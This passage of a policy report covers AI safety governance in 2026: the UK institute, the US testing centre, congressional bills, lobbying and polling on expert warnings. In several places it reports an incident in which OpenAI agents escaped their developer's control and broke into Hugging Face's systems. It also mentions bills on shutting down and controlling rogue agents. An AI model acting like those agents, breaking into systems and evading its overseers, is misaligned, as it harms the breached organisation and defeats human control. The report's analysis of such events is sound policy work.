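Supporters of the institute can argue that Parliament needs to know what tests can detect before it requires them. The institute has also given legislators an obvious candidate for new powers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments to the cyber bill on statutory powers for the institute, which Lord Tarassenko proposed in response to the summer's incidents. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) refers to another proposed clause, covering "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Without an existing body of experts, peers would have had to propose creating one or giving the work to regulators who may not understand frontier models.

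Critics can point to the July debate, in which the minister answered questions about a law by praising the institute. Voluntary testing may also give ministers a reason to avoid legislating. The institute needs companies' cooperation and might lose access to their models under strict rules, so a minister who values that access could reasonably hesitate to impose them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China on powerful AI, but describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

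The timing is evidence against blaming the institute for the missing bill. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the policy of regulating AI at the point of use to 2022, a year before the institute existed. Labour then promised binding rules in 2024, when the institute was already testing models, so voluntary testing did not stop the government from wanting a law. Even without the institute, the government's wish for growth and dependence on American companies would have been reasons to delay. The institute probably made the delay easier to defend, which may have prolonged it somewhat.

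The claim that the institute prepares the way for a law is also unproven. After nearly three years of testing, there was still no legislation on frontier developers when the July incidents occurred, and the government's amendment followed those incidents. The institute may have helped ministers respond within months, but Narayan and his officials could also have borrowed ideas from California or from existing rules on reporting cyber-attacks. The regulations under the new clause should provide better evidence. If they require developers to undergo the kinds of tests the institute has developed, its research will have shaped binding rules. If they only require hospitals and power companies to report incidents, AI developers will still decide for themselves whether to give the institute access.

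## The US Congress: the federal AI testing centre and the warnings of 2026

The United States also has a government centre that tests AI models, but its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, and in June 2026 the Trump administration told it to stop publishing its findings. Over the next three months AI safety got far more attention in Congress. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. By early December Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI. More expert advice probably would not have changed this, because the main obstacles were a dispute over state laws and a president who opposed regulation.

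### Where Congress gets technical advice

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had a technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment. Committee heads asked it for studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* says the office produced some 750 reports, or about 33 a year. Congress closed it as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. At the time, the office cost $22 million a year ($45 million in today's money).

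The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took on some of this work in 2019 with a team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing". In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81% of senior congressional staff said access to nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

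Members therefore rely heavily on outsiders. The Belfer Center names think tanks, universities, lobbyists and temporary fellows among their sources. The fellows are technical specialists who are paid by fellowships to work in congressional offices. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a software developer who joined the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Five months later Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, released the year's most detailed AI proposal. If the fellow worked on it, this was the kind of help for allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. Some critics think such fellowships have too many links to the technology industry.

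AI companies also brief Congress. They employ many of the people who understand the technology best, but those people have a stake in the rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff on AI, gives the example of Nvidia, whose staff know a great deal about chips but whose revenue depends on who is allowed to buy them.

But ignorance can't fully explain Congress's inaction. Obernolte and Trahan's draft ran to nearly 270 pages, so at least some members could get a detailed bill written. Congress could also rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment at any time, for perhaps $100 million a year. Kosar says few politicians will argue for this because voters often think Congress already has too many staff.

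### The testing centre's decline

The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

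Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year. The National Transportation Safety Board requested more than 14 times that amount for 2026. The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

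The centre still had a good deal of access to AI companies. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told it to pause public reports on the models it reviewed.

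This pause limited how much the centre could help legislators. A British minister could quote the institute's published test of Mythos, but members of Congress had no new public findings to quote when OpenAI's agents escaped a month after the pause began. In August, members started asking why the reports had stopped. Outside safety bodies could not see much of the government's work either, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right later asked the White House to explain how it reviewed models.

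The centre has probably influenced companies more than Congress. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group for about two weeks while the centre tested it further. Even so, a White House official said that OpenAI had not needed permission to release it.

Like its British counterpart, the centre also gave legislators a body to which they could assign new powers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have required companies to report accidents to the centre. The draft would also have established the centre in law and had it license auditors. Their July bill gave the licensing role to a new under secretary of commerce instead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points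 out that no law sets out the centre's current responsibilities, so it depends on goodwill, much as the British institute does.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, in which case the centre might have more influence on the president's decisions but be less useful to Congress, which needs findings it can see and trust.

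### How few AI bills Congress decides

Congress seldom acted on AI bills even before the centre's troubles. *From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, tracks the outcomes of 150 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2017 to August 2025.

| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Placed on a chamber's calendar but not taken up | 13 |
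| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. Khan and colleagues define an "action rate" as the share of bills that Congress either passed or declined, and report 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for all bills. But by their own counts, Congress acted on four of 150 AI bills, which is 2.7%. The outcomes also add up to only 146. At the rate for all bills, Congress would have acted on about nine of the 150, so AI bills did somewhat worse than the already low average.

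Khan and colleagues also used a regression to test whether 12 characteristics, such as a bill's topic and its sponsor's party, predicted stalling. Only the number of sponsors seemed to matter, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The evidence for this is weak, though if the finding held up it would be a problem for advocates who recruit sponsors. The p-value is 0.027, but the correction they say they applied for testing 12 characteristics at once would require about 0.004. Stalling could also increase the number of sponsors, since a bill that sits in committee for two years has more time to attract them.

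Counting bills misses provisions that pass as part of larger bills. In July 2026, for example, the House put an AI incident reporting programme for the Pentagon into its version of the annual defence bill. Leaving out such provisions probably doesn't change the overall picture. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a later study of 1,419 state bills by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Agreement between the parties was the decisive factor in whether a state bill became law, and Congress had very little such agreement in 2026.

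### The events of 2026

The dates below come mainly from reports by Lau and colleagues, including *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Obernolte and Trahan release a draft framework for frontier AI, the Great American AI Act |
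| 16–21 July | The AI platform Hugging Face discloses a break-in, and OpenAI admits that its agent was responsible |
| 21–23 July | Members introduce three bills on frontier AI |
| 30 July | Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, says she and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, will advance an AI bill after the August recess |
| By 10 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI could kill everyone |
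| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agree |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 16 September | Twenty organisations write to the Senate asking for binding safety standards |
| 29 September | Semafor reports that the Senate talks have stalled; AI executives sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump |
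| 3 November | Democrats win majorities in both houses |
| November | House members from both parties launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |

### Did the resignation move the Senate bill?

Coxon's resignation got much of the credit for September's activity in Congress. Coxon had said that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that the resignation had largely motivated the bill by Thune, Klobuchar and the Republican senator Ted Cruz. Semafor's own report, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), makes a weaker claim. It says that the warnings jolted some lawmakers into paying attention, and describes the bill as already "in-the-works".

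The dates support the weaker claim. Almost six weeks before Coxon's warning made news, Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that Klobuchar had promised to advance the bill "immediately" after the recess. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, the three senators were close to proposing it at about the same time, but disagreements with Anthropic delayed them. The bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023. The resignation therefore didn't produce the bill, and senators would probably have returned to it in September anyway.

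There is little sign that Coxon's warning won the bill more support among Republicans. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Thune was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

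Most of the other proposals also came before the resignation.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Companies must show that they take reasonable precautions, and the government may test their products | 2023, as an earlier bill |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI | 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Large developers publish safety frameworks and undergo outside assessment | June 2026, as a draft |
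| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | A framework for testing models before deployment, with voluntary incident reports | 21 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Developers must be able to suspend or shut down their models | 23 July |
| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | No company may develop or deploy superintelligence | Announced 3 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | A federal agency develops ways to find and control AI agents | Announced 9 September |

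### Incidents and warnings from insiders

The break-in at Hugging Face does only slightly better on the same test. Senator Mark Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so he can hardly have written it in response. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed two days later, but its first definition, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", had already appeared in the *Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft from June. The Kill Switch Act is harder to judge because its sponsors could have written a bill with one main idea in a week, or they could already have had it ready.

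After July, though, legislators repeatedly named the incidents when they explained why Congress should act. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, a group of senators called the OpenAI escape a "dramatic example" of the risks. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it too. After Coxon resigned, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a letter asking for a vote on their bill, but in the passages quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they attribute the urgency to "rogue AI agent swarms".

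The incidents probably had more influence on legislators' arguments, while the resignation had more on how much attention the subject got in September. This distinction is rough because legislators don't always give the reasons that moved them. A senator can more safely cite a documented break-in than an employee's prediction, even if the prediction is what worried them. The incidents and the resignation also reinforced each other. People had been hearing about escaped agents for seven weeks when Coxon's warning reached them, and it might have got much less attention a year earlier.

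Other insiders had spoken up before Coxon that summer. In late July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Their petition was milder than Coxon's warning and did not call for a pause, which may be why press reports in September credited Coxon and not the petition.

Solender notes that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, citing the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But the president supported those laws. Congress also acted quickly after the Chatsworth crash, but that crash was deadly and the House had already voted for train control. The OpenAI incident killed nobody, and neither house had voted for any of the frontier AI bills.

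The White House responded to the September warnings faster than Congress did. Trump signed an accord on frontier safety with AI executives 15 days after calling the warnings a hoax. The Associated Press also dates a series of his policy changes from the resignation. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had proposed much the same on 15 September, saying that companies could "self-regulate" and that he and Trump were summoning their leaders to the White House.

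An accord like this could give legislators a reason to stop working on a law, as voluntary testing may have done in Britain. The signing itself came too late to stall the Senate talks, because Semafor had reported the stall before dawn in Washington that day. The prospect of a White House meeting might have contributed to the stall, since Republicans had known about it for two weeks. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

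### Safety groups and the fight over state laws

Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter of 16 September, which was published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, which had sponsored California's bills, and Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that states could add to.

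The last request concerned pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than several. Republican leaders tried to block state AI laws through Trump's tax bill in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The provision had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes a plan in March 2026, after two failed attempts, to attach pre-emption to popular bills on children's online safety. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reports another round of talks on a similar package in June.

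Safety groups opposed pre-emption alongside powerful state officials. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents in 2025. Republican senators probably gave more weight to governors of their own party than to campaign groups, so the vote is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

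Pre-emption also divided people who wanted a safety law. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the June draft would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois for three years, though only where they regulated the development of models. The FRONTIER Act kept a three-year pre-emption, and Roll Call reports that this made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. These advocates may have helped to hold back the most comprehensive safety bill in Congress. Their position was reasonable if they expected the federal standard to be weaker than the state laws it replaced, since those laws stay in place if Congress passes nothing. But most states have no frontier law, and people there got no protection from Congress.

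The clearest sign that the groups may have had influence came in November. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. These changes are close to what the letter had requested, but Obernolte has not signed on to them. Trahan's party had also just won the House, so she may have preferred this version all along and dropped the compromise when she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had also opposed a weak federal standard that overrode state laws.

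The groups may also have affected oversight. On 31 July, watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and by mid-September Hawley was planning an inquiry and had sent OpenAI 16 questions. Hawley has long criticised technology companies, so he might well have done this without being asked.

### What companies spent and wanted

Federal disclosures show how much companies spend on lobbying, and Transformer gives totals for 2025 of $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Together, the four spent $48.5 million, slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's last annual budget in today's money and almost five times the testing centre's budget. The totals include lobbying on subjects unrelated to AI safety and exclude spending on election campaigns.

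Not all of this money was spent opposing safety law. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that OpenAI had moved away from wanting Congress simply to override state laws and now wanted it to build on them. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now", which is almost exactly Kingdon's idea. Anthropic backed progressively stronger state bills.

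Companies that supported regulation in general still resisted particular clauses. According to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report, in the July talks Anthropic wanted to strengthen the bill by requiring companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly. But it also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and removing that power would have weakened the bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that by September negotiators were discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release, with companies able to challenge the decision. This may have been an attempt to meet Anthropic's objection, though the timing alone isn't enough to show that.

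Pre-emption, the federal law companies wanted most, kept failing despite their spending, and so did the bills that safety groups preferred. Butler and Miller found that opposition predicted a state bill's fate better than support did. Something similar seems to have happened in Congress, where each side had enough allies to block bills it disliked but too few to pass the ones it wanted.

### Voters and the new Congress

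Members introduced all of these bills before the election, so its result can't explain why they did. But the approaching election may have delayed a deal. Semafor reported in June that many Democrats would rather wait until after it, when they might have more control over the final law. Democrats now have at least a 259–173 majority in the House and 56 of 100 seats in the Senate.

Public concern gives the new majority a reason to act, but it is less clear what voters want done. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two subjects, and someone angry about a local data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on whether Congress should require audits of frontier models.

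The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began with more than two dozen House members and has three chairs, two Democrats and one Republican. It plans to help write AI bills and to quickly assess the causes of AI failures. Like the veterans' caucus that employed Zelizer, it could give its members advice from a source they trust. Its effect on legislation is impossible to judge after a few weeks. The House may also set up a special committee on AI, although some incoming committee heads are lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority.

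Trump remains the largest obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Trump's position could change, however. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the end of January 2027.

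### Federal law in early December 2026

No federal statute required developers of frontier AI to test their models for catastrophic risks, hire auditors, publish a safety framework, report safety incidents or be able to shut a model down. These requirements existed only in bills and drafts. Congress had not pre-empted state laws either, so the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois still stood.

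The three federal arrangements on frontier safety were all voluntary for companies. An executive order of 2 June suggested that companies give the government new models for a 30-day review before release. Several companies had testing agreements with the centre, and their executives had signed the September accord. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep to the accord.

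Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one AI measure as enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and does not address frontier safety.

Older laws also gave the government considerable power over AI companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its most advanced models, then lifted the controls after a few weeks of negotiation. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. Trump therefore had some grounds for saying that the government already had "tremendous" power over them. But officials decide when to use that power, and it does not require every frontier developer to take precautions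 in advance.

The annual defence bill was the most likely way for Congress to pass more AI legislation before the end of the year. The House's July version included the Pentagon's incident reporting programme, and House leaders of both parties wanted the final text to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Neither provision would set safety rules for companies that develop frontier models.

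## What expert warnings do to public opinion about AI

A safety body that cannot persuade legislators can try to persuade voters instead. For this to produce a law, warnings must change what people believe, the new beliefs must make people want legislation, and legislators must respond. Experiments show fairly clearly that messages about AI change beliefs. These messages have less effect on support for government action, and one large experiment found no detectable effect two months later. It is even less certain that Congress follows public opinion on AI's dangers.

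### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

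Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, while a control group read nothing. One group read about existential risk, here meaning that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe for humanity. The second read about AI's immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

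The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the p-values are corrected for testing that many.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
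| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms is the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not reappear in the larger June experiment. If anything, the existential headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

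The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading five gloomy stories about AI, whatever their specific subject. The experiments also can't rule out that warnings about one risk distract institutions from another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a person can worry about two risks at once, but a regulator or funder may have to choose between them.

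A longer and more vivid warning may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered a survey before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The respondents had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Support for action could hardly have risen, because 93% of respondents already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

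### Scientists, journalists and unlabelled messages

Two experiments found that the same warning was almost equally persuasive whether it came from an expert or someone else. This suggests that the expert source is not the main reason people believe expert warnings.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental effects or to read nothing. Some read that AI saves energy and others that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and the text came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points from either source. The choice of messenger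 clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that a human policy expert had written the message, told others that an expert AI model had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point more with the human expert label than with the AI label or no label, a difference well within the range of chance, although most participants believed the labels.

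However, every version in both experiments relied on some expert authority. The journalist's text reported scientists' findings, and Gallegos and colleagues had the AI model use evidence and expert endorsements. The experiments therefore show that it hardly matters who delivers an expert's message, but they don't show that expertise is irrelevant. A newspaper can probably pass on safety bodies' findings without making them less persuasive. Legislators may care more about who delivers the message, as Camp and colleagues suspect, but the evidence for that is weak.

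Neither experiment was about catastrophic AI risk, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. Experts seem to have less influence when people have strong intuitions. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes research on whether people think AI could be sentient (able to have good or bad experiences). Participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a colleague who seems entirely human but turns out to be an AI. They read that experts unanimously agreed Emma had real feelings, but 70% still rated an ant as more sentient.

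Caviola also compared people who learned that experts considered an AI sentient with people who received no expert opinion. He writes that the expert view raised ratings slightly, but the averages he gives are lower with it (8.6) than without it (13.8). The two figures may be swapped. Either way, the gap is only about five points on a 100-point scale.

Expert warnings may be more persuasive when experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. Safety bodies can't claim a consensus that AI will cause extinction, because the median machine learning researcher in a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi put the chance of an outcome that bad at 5%. Safety bodies can truthfully say that many experts take the risk seriously, but this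 is a weaker message than the ones in the experiments.

### From beliefs to demands for action

The environmental experiment also shows that beliefs can change much more than support for policy. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points on average, but it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. Even that increase is uncertain, because it was statistically significant only in the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues used, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. It would fall just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test. The control group already leaned towards regulation, which may be one reason the text added so little.

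*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on policy. It reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Some read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced version of an invented politician's statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The pessimistic version warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised policies to protect workers.

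| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about AI. The pessimistic statement therefore increased support for political intervention but not willingness to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% then did so on the petition website.

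About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups. With about 750 people per group, a rough calculation suggests they would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed one half that size. The United States had also elected a president and Germany's government had fallen in the meantime. Still, a lasting effect would be surprising, because people had read only one short statement. A campaign to influence a vote six months away would probably have to keep repeating its message.

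These were political statements about jobs, not expert warnings about extinction, and people may be easier to persuade about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They repeatedly showed each person four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about existential risk and want to mobilise the public, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

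The method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how persuasive any message is on its own. The test also took place before the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave campaigners a real example of AI escaping its developer's control.

Campaigners have since tried to combine the two subjects. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages. The message that worked with both groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, and then discussed catastrophe. This was not a randomised experiment, so it doesn't show that the order matters, but a randomised experiment could easily test that.

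### What the 2026 polls asked

Opinion polls seldom show why people hold their views. The poll wording and results below come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a separate set of Pew survey results (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times article reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run partly by the Associated Press.

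| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace" | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Pew Research Center, June | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned, 37% equally concerned and excited, 9% more excited |
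| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Whether government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| AP-NORC, published in October | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, published in October | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |

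Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's October poll can't be compared reliably, because the pollsters differed and worded their questions slightly differently. Pew's total includes people who were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers. If we count Pew's unsure respondents, the share who thought AI was moving too fast seems almost the same in both polls, which might suggest that the summer's incidents and September's warnings had no effect. If we leave them out, 75% of the rest said "too quickly", and concern seems to have fallen by October.

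CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) polled 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The interviews began four days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. Without results for the same question from a month earlier, we can't tell how much of this worry was new.

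### Other causes of rising concern

Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement is the most useful for following changes because Pew has asked it every year since 2021. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

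The jump came in 2023, the year of the best-known expert warning, the May statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT that year, or read about students and office workers using it, and the poll cannot separate these causes. The results then stayed flat while experts kept issuing warnings, which makes it harder to credit the warnings for the jump. This doesn't prove that the warnings failed, since familiarity with AI may have reassured some people while warnings alarmed others.

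Other measures did rise in 2026. Semafor reports a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which nearly 40% of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. In the same poll, nearly 80% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 70% expected job losses. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

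CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Fear of losing their jobs may make people more willing to believe that AI is dangerous, or they may distrust AI for another reason and expect job losses as a result. In either case, a safety body can't treat people's belief that AI is dangerous as evidence that they have heard its warnings.

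Internet searches suggest that reported harms get more public attention than warnings do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the first international AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data doesn't show what people concluded.

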